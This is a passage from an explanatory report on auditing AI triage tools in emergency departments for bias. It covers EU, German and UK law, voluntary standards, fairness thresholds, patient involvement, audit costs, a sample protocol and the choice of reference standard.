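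Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test against metrics set in advance but does not specify which ones, so a provider might test overall accuracy and leave out undertriage by group. Providers have to describe accuracy for specific groups in the technical file they keep for regulators, but they have to include such results in the instructions for hospitals only "when appropriate". European hospitals, like American ones, should therefore ask for these results in the purchase contract.

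Article 26 also requires a hospital to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for a fairness audit, because a department that sees few critically ill patients from a given minority may need several years of records to estimate that group's undertriage rate. The auditor should therefore arrange a longer retention period with the hospital's data protection officer before the earliest logs are deleted.

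The fundamental rights assessment under Article 27 must describe:

- how, how long and how often the hospital will use the system,
- which groups it is likely to affect,
- the specific risks of harm to them,
- how staff will oversee it,
- what the hospital will do if the harm occurs, including how patients can complain.

The hospital then sends the results to the national authority that supervises AI systems. The hospital may reuse an assessment from a similar case or one the provider carried out, and it must update the information when something changes.

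The duty in Article 27 is to consider harm in advance, and a hospital could meet it without measuring any error rates on its own patients. Breaches of Article 26 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The Act sets no such fine for breaches of Article 27, although member states can set their own penalties. A good audit gives the hospital evidence for its assessment, which would otherwise probably repeat what the provider supplied.

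### Using ethnicity and health data to find bias

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include health and ethnic origin, but not sex or age. But a patient's acuity level and diagnosis are health data, so even an audit that only compares men with women needs an exception. Hospitals may find one in national laws on the quality of care. An exception for ethnicity data is harder to find, because those laws may not cover it and hospitals seldom need it for treatment.

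The AI Act originally added an exception for bias testing that only providers of high-risk systems could use. Article 4a, in force since July 2026, extends it to deployers, and to providers of other AI systems. A provider of a high-risk system may process special categories where this is strictly necessary for the bias work that Article 10 requires. A hospital may do so where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Undertriage of one ethnic group fits that description. The article permits this work without requiring it, and all six of its safeguards apply to both:

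- **Other data won't do.** The hospital has to show that synthetic or anonymised data couldn't answer the question. Invented cases are enough for a counterfactual test, but they can't reveal how often the tool undertriaged real patients. Truly anonymous records would also be enough for some comparisons, though a small group with rare conditions is hard to anonymise.
- **Limits on reuse, and security.** The hospital must use up-to-date protection, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. It also needs technical barriers against using the data for anything else.
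- **Controlled access.** Only authorised people bound by confidentiality may see the data, and the hospital must document who does.
- **No other parties.** The data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties".
- **Deletion.** The hospital must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An auditor who wants to test the tool again afterwards should keep the summary counts, and may need to justify a fresh extract of records.
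- **Written reasons.** The hospital's records must explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have worked.

The ban on access by other parties is awkward for a hospital without statisticians, which may want to hire a university team, because the Act doesn't define "other parties". On a lenient reading, a contractor who works only on the hospital's instructions is part of the hospital's own processing. The GDPR partly supports this reading, since its definition of "third party" excludes such contractors. On a strict reading, Parliament and the Council chose a different term from the GDPR's and meant to exclude everyone outside the organisation. The Act's phrase "otherwise accessed" suggests that even letting an auditor log in to the hospital's system could be a breach.

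Until a court or regulator settles this, the safest arrangement is for the auditor to write the analysis code and hospital staff to run it. The auditor receives only tables of counts, with very small counts removed. This makes the audit somewhat less independent, because the auditor can't check the records behind the tables. The same ban stops a hospital that relies on Article 4a from sending patient-level ethnicity data to the provider, which is usually the only party able to retrain the model. It also stops hospitals from pooling such records to study small groups, though they can still pool counts. A university may have a separate legal basis in national research law, which Article 4a doesn't take away.

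In a joint opinion of January 2026 on the Commission's draft, Europe's data protection authorities accepted bias testing as a purpose but asked for strict necessity, a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards, according to National Law Review's *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* (2026). Without such limits, permission to process ethnicity data for any possible bias in any AI system could become an excuse to collect it everywhere, and a leak of patients' ethnicity and illnesses would do irreversible harm. The final text does require strict necessity.

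The argument for extending the Act's exception to hospitals is that they hold the patients' outcomes but couldn't use the exception before July 2026. Consent from each patient is a poor substitute in an emergency department, because some patients are unconscious or confused and those who refuse may differ from those who agree. On balance the extension was right, since an undertriage gap that nobody is allowed to measure will probably persist. But the extension doesn't create data, and many continental hospitals don't record ethnicity.

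### Germany's attempt to fix the criteria for triage

Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR lists criteria that doctors may use to choose between patients. In EU discrimination law, the Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers race and ethnic origin in healthcare, and a 2004 directive covers sex in access to services, but no directive gives patients similar general protection against discrimination by disability or age. That protection is mostly left to member states. Germany has tried to legislate for the hardest triage decisions.

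In 2020, nine people with disabilities and serious illnesses complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. They feared that if intensive care beds ran out during the pandemic, doctors would pass them over. Guidelines from medical societies gave priority to patients likely to survive, but treated other illnesses and frailty as signs of a poor outlook. The court saw a risk that doctors would treat a disability as one of those signs. The constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of disability, and in December 2021 the court ruled that parliament had violated it by failing to protect disabled people in such decisions. Parliament had to act without delay but could choose how.

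Section 5c of Germany's Infection Protection Act took effect in December 2022. When an infectious disease left too few intensive care places, doctors could allocate them only by each patient's current, short-term chance of survival. Other illnesses counted only if they considerably reduced that chance. The law ruled out age, disability, frailty, quality of life and longer-term life expectancy as criteria. Two experienced doctors had to agree on each decision, and they couldn't take a place from one patient to give it to another.

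A rule like this changes what an auditor looks for. An AI tool that ranked patients by expected years of life would have broken the German law even if it was accurate and even-handed. The auditor would have needed to know what the model predicts, over what period, and whether it uses a frailty score. Age would have been the difficult input because it helps predict short-term survival, but the law listed it among the excluded criteria. A developer and a disability group could have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model was allowed to use it.

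The question became less pressing when the court struck down the rules in a decision of September 2025, published that November. This time the complainants were emergency and intensive care doctors. The court agreed that the rules restricted their professional freedom, which includes the freedom to decide on treatment, and held that the federal parliament had no power to impose them. Parliament's power over infectious disease covers measures to fight the disease, whereas rationing beds deals with its consequences. The court didn't rule that survival was the wrong criterion or that the protections for disabled patients went too far.

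The 2021 ruling on the duty to protect disabled people still stands, but Germany's 16 states are now mainly responsible for writing the rules. An auditor there has to check the relevant state's law as well as the constitution and medical guidelines. None of this has ever applied to ordinary emergency triage, where everyone is treated but some patients wait longer than others.

### Equality law in Great Britain

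The Equality Act 2010 covers England, Wales and Scotland, while Northern Ireland has separate laws. The Act's protected characteristics include race, sex, disability, age, religion and sexual orientation, and race includes ethnic and national origin. For services such as healthcare, the Act doesn't protect under-18s from age discrimination.

Indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact in American law, occurs when an organisation applies a "provision, criterion or practice" to everyone and it puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The person who complains must also suffer that disadvantage. Using a triage tool for all patients is such a practice. The organisation can justify the practice by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

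Sorting patients quickly and safely is clearly a legitimate aim, but proportionality is harder to show. A court would consider how well the tool serves the aim, how serious the disadvantage is, and whether the hospital could have achieved the same result with less harm. A hospital that never compared cut-offs or looked at another product would find it hard to show that it had no less harmful option. Saving money alone doesn't justify discrimination.

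A patient who claims that an AI triage system indirectly discriminates doesn't have to explain why it disadvantages their group. This matters because patients can't inspect the model. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority and older civil servants passed a promotion test at lower rates than others, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that they didn't need to show the reason.

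NHS hospitals also have a public sector equality duty, which requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty concerns how a hospital makes decisions and doesn't guarantee equal results. It continues for as long as a policy is in use, and the hospital can't delegate it to a supplier.

The leading case on software is *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), about live facial recognition. The Court of Appeal had no clear evidence that the software was biased by race or sex, but found that the police had breached the public sector equality duty because they had never tried to establish whether it was. The supplier had refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The court understood those reasons but held that the refusal didn't release the police from their duty.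 A court could apply the same reasoning to an NHS trust that bought a triage tool relying only on the vendor's assurances. The equality duty is the closest equivalent in British law to a duty to audit, and unlike the EU's future duties, it already applies.

The UK also makes it easier to involve outsiders in audits. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to process data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation to review equality of treatment between groups. They may not use the data to make decisions about particular individuals, and people can object in writing to the use of their data. This provision has no equivalent to the ban on access by other parties in Article 4a of the EU AI Act, so an NHS trust can hire a university under an ordinary data processing contract.

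### The British device regulator

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, but it has no separate fairness test for AI. The UK government said in *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, a reply to its advisers on new technology, that the general safety and performance requirements in the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 already cover bias and poor generalisation, meaning failure on patients unlike those in the training data. Manufacturers must hold documented evidence that their product meets these requirements for its intended use.

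The level of scrutiny the evidence receives depends on the product's class. Under the 2002 rules, manufacturers can certify much medical software themselves, without an outside body reviewing the evidence before sale. The requirements also don't specify which groups to compare or how large a gap in undertriage is acceptable.

Ministers agreed in 2026 to change the system. In September 2025, the MHRA had set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, chaired by NHS consultant Alastair Denniston. The Faculty of Public Health, a professional body for public health specialists, urged the Commission to make the MHRA require results for subgroups and fairness measures such as calibration in each group. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), its main conclusion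 was that regulation should become more proportionate, system-wide and "lifecycle-based", which means following a product throughout its use. The Commission also recommended stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

The UK government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) lists the first steps. The MHRA's AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and regulators try out ways to oversee new products, will test how to monitor devices after hospitals start using them. The agency has promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices and will consult in 2027 on which software counts as a device and how to classify it.

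For triage, the classification decision may matter most, because a higher class would require an outside assessor to review the tool before it reaches hospitals. But accepting a recommendation doesn't change the law, and a trust that buys a tool this winter still relies on the 2002 regulations. The equality duty gives the trust a reason to ask for subgroup results, which the device rules don't clearly require the manufacturer to provide.

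### One audit result under EU and UK law

Suppose a hospital audits a triage tool that does not take ethnicity into account. Over two years, 400 patients from one ethnic minority should have been in the two most urgent levels, but the tool placed 60 of them lower, an undertriage rate of 15%. For white patients, the rate was 9% (180 of 2,000). Nurses usually followed the tool. With this many patients, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

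In 2028, a regulator could begin by examining an EU hospital's fairness audit. The hospital would have to produce its written reasons for using ethnicity data and show that it met the other safeguards in Article 4a, or identify another legal basis.

The tool may also breach the Racial Equality Directive. It is neutral on its face, but the figures suggest that it puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. Once a patient has established facts like these, the hospital has to prove that it didn't discriminate. It would need to show that using the tool was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Necessity would be difficult to prove if a different cut-off would have narrowed the gap with slightly more overtriage.

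The AI Act adds duties that apply even if no patient complains. If the hospital has reason to think the tool presents a risk to health or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose, Article 26 requires it to inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend use of the tool. To judge what is acceptable, the hospital would want to know how large the gap was when nurses worked alone. If the nurses undertriaged 20% of the minority patients, switching the tool off could make matters worse. The provider would have to investigate the cause with the hospital and, if the tool doesn't comply with the Act, correct or withdraw it. The hospital would also have to update its fundamental rights assessment.

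In England, the discrimination claim would be similar. A patient whom the tool undertriaged could rely on the 15% and 9% figures without having to explain the difference, and the trust would have to justify its use of the tool as proportionate. A court reviewing the equality duty would look at the trust's records to see whether it checked for racial bias before adopting the tool and what managers did after seeing the audit. No British rule requires the trust to suspend the tool automatically, but continuing to use it unchanged without recording reasons would be hard to defend. The trust could also report the problem to the MHRA, which could ask the manufacturer for its evidence on bias.

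Lowering the cut-off for the minority group alone is the legally riskiest way to correct a disparity in triage in both the EU and the UK. It treats patients differently because of their ethnicity, which is direct discrimination, and the general justification defence doesn't cover direct discrimination. Both systems have exceptions for measures that compensate for disadvantage, but relying on one for individual triage decisions would be risky for a hospital. Retraining the model on a better label, or lowering the cut-off for everyone, avoids the problem. In the EU, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, so the hospital should leave the change to the existing provider or get that provider's agreement first.

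## From law, standards and ethics to a written protocol

The laws that apply to a hospital's triage tool don't set a numerical limit on the gap in undertriage between patient groups. The auditor and the hospital have to choose one and write it into a protocol before anyone extracts patient data. The protocol also fixes which decision the audit covers, which groups to compare, which harms count, what makes a triage decision correct, how to measure errors, and who has to act if the tool fails.

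All of this has to be settled before the audit because people judge differently once they have seen the results. Suppose an audit finds undertriage of 15% in one ethnic group and 9% in another. A manager who likes the tool can then decide that any gap under 10 percentage points is acceptable, and a critic can set the limit at 5. Also, if an auditor compares 20 groups on three measures, about three of the 60 comparisons will look statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, even if the tool treats everyone alike.

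Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, describe a careful audit that set no such limit. They tested two models at Stanford that predict which patients may die within a year, so that staff can discuss those patients' wishes for care. Doctors on a cancer ward said whether they would be surprised if each patient died within a year. They would not have been surprised in 105 cases, and the commercial model flagged 28 of these. It flagged two of the 22 cases in which the patient was Hispanic with race recorded as "other". The team checked whether the confidence intervals overlapped, which helps to show whether a difference is more than chance. They left the staff who saw the results to decide whether the difference was acceptable.

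### What the voluntary standards require

Several organisations have published voluntary standards that a hospital could use when writing a protocol. They cover procedure well but contain almost no numbers.

In the US, the Joint Commission, one of the country's largest hospital accreditors, issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in September 2025, which CHAI (2025) called the first instalment of their work together. Risk and bias assessment is one of the guidance's seven elements, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in JAMA, summarises what this element asks of hospitals: request bias data and model cards from vendors, test on local data, run regular bias audits, and reduce bias before and after deployment. The summary gives no limit for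 acceptable bias.

The Joint Commission and CHAI left the details to later playbooks, which were to lead to a voluntary certification programme in 2026 (Fierce Healthcare, *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*). Their guidance is also non-binding (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*).

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) sets out 30 recommendations from 117 experts in 50 countries. It recommends that developers identify likely sources of bias, collect data on patients' traits, and measure and correct any bias they find. It says a fair tool should perform equally well for every group or at least show "highly similar performance". Its only numerical fairness limit, given as an example in a table, is a "statistical parity difference" between −0.1 and 0.1. In triage, the share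 of patients whom the tool rates urgent could then differ by at most 10 percentage points between groups.

That would be a poor limit for triage. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients over 80 need urgent care, compared with 15 of every 100 patients in their twenties. A tool that rates 25 of every 100 patients in each group as urgent has a parity difference of zero, yet it misses at least 15 of the 40 older patients who need urgent care. The experts didn't offer something firmer because the organisers surveyed them on an early draft and discarded the recommendations that attracted the most criticism, which were mainly those that specified particular methods.

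*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) is more helpful on choosing groups. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to its recommendations, called STANDING Together. Under these recommendations, anyone developing or testing a tool should name the groups at risk in advance, with help from research, clinical experts and people with relevant personal experience. They should report each group's results with the uncertainty, look for problems in groups that nobody named, and plan how to monitor and reduce the risks. Developers, evaluators and auditors decide for themselves when a disparity is large enough to investigate. Regulators told the project that they too found it hard to choose a threshold.

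TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI are for research papers. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* lists the minimum that a paper on a prediction model should report. It addresses fairness throughout and is aimed mainly at models that don't generate text. PROBAST+AI (Moons and colleagues, 2025) is a set of questions for judging a study's quality, risk of bias and relevance to the reader's own patients. An auditor can use both to assess a vendor's published evidence, but there may be little to assess. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a review of nine studies on breast cancer reports, found that only one study fully reported how it addressed fairness and six reported nothing about it.

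Two standards cover how organisations manage bias. BS 30440, a British specification from 2023, gives assessors criteria for checking healthcare AI products, including whether they lead to equitable outcomes. Under IEEE 7003, an engineering standard on algorithmic bias, developers keep a "bias profile" that records their decisions about bias throughout a system's life. Both leave organisations to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

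The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on bias, prEN 18283, to support the EU AI Act. Once the European Commission formally recognises such a standard, regulators must presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the Act it covers. prEN 18283 is unlikely to set numerical requirements for triage, since it must also apply to software that screens job applicants.

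### The medical algorithmic audit

The standards say less about how to carry out an audit from start to finish. Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues proposed a procedure in *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), which adapts a method for technology companies that audit their own systems. It has six stages. For a triage tool, they would go roughly like this:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors write down what the tool is for, which patients and staff it should help, and what harm it could do.
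2. **Mapping.** They follow a patient from the front desk to the first doctor and list what could go wrong at each point, such as an oximeter reading too high on dark skin. They rank these failures by how severe, how likely and how hard to notice they are.
3. **Collecting documents.** They gather the statement of intended use, descriptions of the training data, earlier test results and the list of known risks.
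4. **Testing.** They look through the tool's errors for patterns, compare groups of patients, and try difficult inputs designed to make the tool fail.
5. **Reflection.** They go back to the ranked list with the test results and decide what to change. The developer might retrain the model, or the hospital might stop using it for certain patients.
6. **After the audit.** They write a report and plan the next audit.

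Some of the same researchers tried this on a tool that finds hip fractures in X-rays of emergency patients. The tool outperformed the radiologists in the study, but the audit found it made more errors on patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease. An audit that compared only sexes or ethnic groups could easily have missed this.

A hospital can follow a protocol fixed in advance and also look through errors for patterns, as long as it reports the two separately. An unexpected pattern is a reason to investigate and, where patients may be in danger, to act at once. To find out whether the pattern is real, the auditor should write it into the next protocol and test for it in new patients.

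### Choosing an acceptable gap

Lu and colleagues asked ten Stanford staff what it means for a model to be fair. Six described similar performance across groups, and two said it depends on how people use the model. These views can lead a hospital to choose different tools. In the invented example below, a department has measured undertriage by its nurses working alone and is considering three tools. Overtriage is the same in every case.

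| | Undertriage, majority group (1,000 urgent patients) | Undertriage, minority group (100 urgent patients) | Gap | Patients undertriaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nurses alone** | 12% | 20% | 8 points | 140 |
| **Tool A** | 8% | 18% | 10 points | 98 |
| **Tool B** | 11% | 12% | 1 point | 122 |
| **Tool C** | 16% | 16% | 0 points | 176 |

If the hospital wants equal error rates, it should test the gap between groups, and on that test it would pick tool C, even though C is worse than B for both groups. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection, because someone who values only equality has to prefer an equal result even when it is worse for everybody.

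If the hospital gives priority to the worst off, it should compare each tool's highest undertriage rate in any group and choose the tool with the lowest, which is tool B at 12%. The protocol has to define "worst off", though, because the term could also mean the sickest patients or those who have the most trouble getting care elsewhere.

If the aim is the greatest total benefit, the hospital should add up the harm to all patients and choose tool A, which undertriages 98. But a small group has little effect on the total, so a tool can do badly for that group and still have the lowest total harm. Compared with A, tool B undertriages 30 more majority patients and 6 fewer minority patients. A hospital that chooses B on these grounds is treating an error in the minority group as at least five times as bad as one in the majority group. This places a heavy burden on the 30 additional majority patients,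 although B would still leave the majority slightly better off than they are with the nurses alone.

A hospital may require only that a tool be no worse than current care, and so compare the tool's results for each group with the nurses' results for the same group. Tools A and B pass this test and C fails. The test is a sensible minimum, but A passes even though it widens the gap between groups from 8 points to 10. The hospital also has to measure the nurses' performance before they start seeing recommendations, because that baseline can't easily be reconstructed later.

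Combining the tests is better than picking one. The hospital could first reject any tool that leaves a group worse off than current care, then any tool whose gap exceeds a set limit, and choose the remaining tool with the least total harm. Someone still has to choose the limit, and that choice can change the result. The hospital would choose tool B with a limit of 5 points and tool A with a limit of 10. If it chose A, a hospital in Britain or the EU might have to justify passing over a less discriminatory option.

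The protocol should also specify whether the limit is a difference or a ratio. American hiring guidelines from 1978 contain a "four-fifths" rule of thumb, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's. A vendor could apply this rule to a triage tool that undertriages 15% of urgent patients in one group and 9% in the other. The tool recognises 85% and 91% of urgent patients, and since 85 is 93% of 91, it would pass. If the vendor compared error rates instead, the tool would fail, because 9 is only 60% of 15. The difference is 6 percentage points either way, so a limit in points is harder to manipulate.

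### Bringing patients into the choice

A statistician can calculate that tool B makes 30 more errors in one group and 6 fewer in the other, but neither the statistician nor the hospital's managers have any special authority to decide whether that trade-off is fair. The patients who would be waiting have at least as strong a claim to take part in the decision.

The STANDING Together project shows how to involve people without technical training. Two of its investigators were patients. A committee of 12 patients and members of the public met every three months and worked on the content and wording. The organisers tested each survey on the committee, defined technical terms, and provided audio recordings and short explanatory videos. They paid the committee's representatives for their time at the final meeting.

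For a triage audit, a patient panel could name groups that staff hadn't thought of, rank the harms and help set the limit. The panel should see the options as numbers of patients a year, since "six more people with serious illnesses sent to the waiting room" is easier to discuss than a difference in rates. Lekadir and colleagues' example of a consultation is a one-day workshop with 15 participants, which a single hospital could manage.

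They also suggest majority voting to identify the most relevant clinical issues. Voting is a bad way to set a fairness limit, because the people most at risk from a gap are often outnumbered. Instead, panel members from an affected group could send a proposed limit back with their reasons, and the hospital, which remains responsible for the decision, could be required to publish its reply. Even then, a dozen volunteers can't represent everyone who uses an emergency department, and people who are homeless or very ill are the least likely to attend.

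Patient involvement is still rare in published work. Of the nine language model studies in the breast cancer review, eight didn't mention it.

### What audits cost and how many hospitals do them

The Stanford team recorded an average of 115 person-hours per audit, ranging from 88 to 145, across three settings (primary care, the cancer ward and general hospital medicine). The audits took eight to ten months in calendar time. Processing and analysing the data took 48 hours. In the two settings where the team asked colleagues for judgments, it spent about 24 hours on the requests and another 24 on organising thank-you chocolates. The doctors took about seven hours to answer. Lu and colleagues estimated that they could repeat an audit in 75 hours because they had already written the code and presentation.

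A triage audit could take less time if outcomes already in the records serve as the reference standard, or more if clinicians have to review hundreds of charts. Most hospitals' first audit will probably take longer than Stanford's 115 hours, because Stanford had experienced researchers and well-organised data, and its total didn't include a patient panel. Eight of the ten staff in Stanford's survey named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits, and five named lack of access to data.

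A hospital with many AI tools would need a lot of time to audit them all. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025. Those reporting at least one use averaged 9.4 of the 16 uses listed. At 115 hours each, auditing all of them would take about 1,080 hours, more than half a year's work for one person. Many of these uses are administrative, such as billing and scheduling, and a hospital can reasonably audit them after its triage tools.

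Among US hospitals using machine learning in their record systems, the share that reported testing all or most of their models for bias rose from 45% in 2023 to 56.9% in 2024, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. Healthcare Dive reported that, in a study of hospitals' predictive models, local testing was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models. So the hospitals that depend most on a vendor's claims may be the least likely to check them.

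These figures probably overstate how many hospitals run a full fairness audit. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asked what proportion of a hospital's predictive AI had been evaluated for bias using data from the hospital or its health system. A hospital could count a brief check, or one that used data from elsewhere in its system. The question also left out generative AI, which 77% of hospitals were using by 2025.

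### A one-page protocol

Suppose Millbrook, an invented American hospital, has a risk model that recommends a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), and a nurse makes the final decision. Its protocol could fit on one page:

| | What Millbrook will do | Duty or value behind it |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | Audit the level the nurse finally assigns and, separately, the tool's recommendation | Section 1557 applies to the hospital's use of the tool, including how nurses respond to it |
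| **Groups** | Compare patients by sex, age, race and ethnicity, disability, and need for an interpreter; also check older patients who need an interpreter | Federal protected characteristics; the patient panel asked for the last group |
| **Harms** | Put undertriage of patients who needed level 1 or 2 first, and overtriage second | Preventing the most serious harm |
| **Reference standard** | Have two clinicians judge a random sample of visits from each group without seeing the nurse's level or the tool's recommendation | Not treating past triage errors as correct |
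| **Measures** | Report undertriage, overtriage and calibration for each group, with margins of error | Openness about uncertainty, as Alderman and colleagues recommend |
| **Current care** | Allow no group's undertriage rate to rise more than 1 point above its rate before the tool | Not making anyone worse off |
| **Gap** | Allow no group's undertriage rate to be more than 3 points above that of all other patients | Equality between groups |
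| **Total harm** | If several cut-offs meet both limits, use the one with the least total harm, counting one undertriage as ten overtriages | Greatest total benefit |
| **Unclear results** | If the margin of error includes the limit, record "unresolved" and review every undertriaged patient in that group | The continuing duty to look for discrimination |
| **Individual needs** | Check that nurses can record how a patient normally speaks, moves and breathes, and can override the tool | Individual assessment of disabled patients |
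| **Response** | Give the chief medical officer 14 days to change the cut-off for everyone, have the vendor correct the model, or stop using it | The duty to reduce the risk of discrimination, without treating patients differently by race |
| **Repeat audits** | Audit every year and after any change to the model or its cut-offs | The continuing duty again |
| **Changes** | Date and explain any later change to the protocol, and still publish the original analysis | Honest reporting |

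Three of these lines contain numbers that no law or standard supplies. The patient panel helped choose the 3-point gap after seeing that, in a group with 200 seriously ill patients a year, it would allow up to six more to be undertriaged than if the group had the same rate as everyone else. The 1-point allowance for current care leaves room for small changes from year to year. Counting one undertriage as ten overtriages is a judgment about how busy the department is. The weight should be higher than ten when beds are free, because overtriage then does little harm, but ten may be too high when the department is full and every overtriaged patient delays someone else. Meeting all three limits would not protect Millbrook from a legal claim, but the protocol would give the hospital a record of its reasons.

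Suppose that in the first year, 28 of 200 seriously ill patients who need an interpreter (14%) are undertriaged when the tool is used, compared with 10% of other seriously ill patients. The 4-point gap is over the limit, but with only 200 patients, its confidence interval runs from about −1 to 9 points, so the protocol classes the result as unresolved. Millbrook can't announce that the tool passed, and staff have to review all 28 cases.

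## Deciding what counts as correct triage

In its first audit, Millbrook found 28 undertriaged patients among the 200 seriously ill ones who needed an interpreter. Both numbers depend on two clinicians' opinion of who was seriously ill. If the auditor had counted the patients who went to intensive care, or had simply accepted the triage nurse's level as right, both numbers would have changed, and the gap between groups might have changed with them. Auditors mostly choose among four reference standards:

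| Reference standard | What it measures | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's recorded level | What staff decided on arrival | Almost nothing, since nearly every visit has one |
| Later outcomes: intensive care, death, emergency procedures | Whether the patient became, or proved to be, seriously ill | Little for the hospital's own records, more for following patients who go home |
| Resources used | How much care clinicians ordered | Little, if the record lists every type of resource |
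| Blinded expert review | What level clinicians would give without seeing the original decision | Many staff hours, so only a sample of visits is affordable |

The first three are cheap because hospitals already hold the data. But the staff whose decisions may be biased produced much of those data.

### The nurse's recorded level

Suppose 100 women and 100 men arrive with illnesses that need urgent care. Nurses rate 80 of the women and 90 of the men as urgent. A developer trains a model on the nurses' ratings, and the model copies them exactly.

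| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need urgent care | 100 | 100 |
| Nurses rate as urgent | 80 | 90 |
| Model rates as urgent | 80 | 90 |
| Undertriage against the nurses' levels | 0 of 80 (0%) | 0 of 90 (0%) |
| Undertriage against true need | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

The model matches the nurses' ratings perfectly, yet it misses twice as many urgent women as men. Suppose the developer improves the model so that it also finds 10 of the 20 urgent women the nurses missed. The nurses rated those 10 women as non-urgent, so the auditor has to record them as overtriage, and the model's score gets worse even though it treats women more fairly.

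Real nurses' triage levels match later events much less often than those in this example. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, studied 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California. Five emergency doctors and three nurses wrote rules for comparing the assigned level with what happened next. A level 3 patient counted as undertriaged if, for example, staff later used a ventilator or a listed urgent drug. A level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two types of resource counted as overtriaged.

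By these rules, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, overtriaging 28.9% and undertriaging 3.3%. The undertriage rate is low because few patients are critically ill, but among those who needed the most critical kinds of treatment, nurses gave only 66% a level 1 or 2. Results for children were worse. MDedge reported that nurses in a northern California health system chose the right level in 34.1% of more than a million children's visits. Both studies used version 4 of the index, which version 5 replaced in 2023.

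After adjusting for age, vital signs, hospital and other factors, Sax and colleagues also found that the risk of undertriage was 18% higher for Black patients than for white patients, and 19% lower for women than for men. The undertriage rate varied threefold between departments.

Some of the racial gap may lie in overtriage. In 2026, researchers wrote software that applies the index's criteria for level 2, such as high-risk symptoms and dangerous vital signs, and compared its results with nurses' choices between levels 2 and 3. They found racial gaps at every site, mostly among patients whom the software rated as lower risk but nurses had moved up. This fits a "benefit-of-the-doubt" effect, in which nurses more readily give relatively stable white patients a level they don't strictly qualify for. An audit that measured only undertriage would miss this effect, which pushes other patients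 back in the queue. The nurses may also have noticed signs of illness that the software didn't use.

### Healthcare costs as a measure of need

An auditor who distrusts the triage levels nurses assign may prefer a measure that computers record automatically. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the standard warning about this. It studied the cost-based American algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments.

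The team had the algorithm's scores, its inputs and the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital flagged patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

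The algorithm was trained to predict the next year's healthcare costs, and it did so about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. An auditor who checked calibration against costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were. Every patient had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations for the gap, such as transport, work, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treated Black patients.

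To see how much this mattered, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients above the enrolment line with sicker Black patients below it until the last patients admitted were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the flagged group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label, and looked at the top 3% of scores from each:

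| Label the model learned to predict | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

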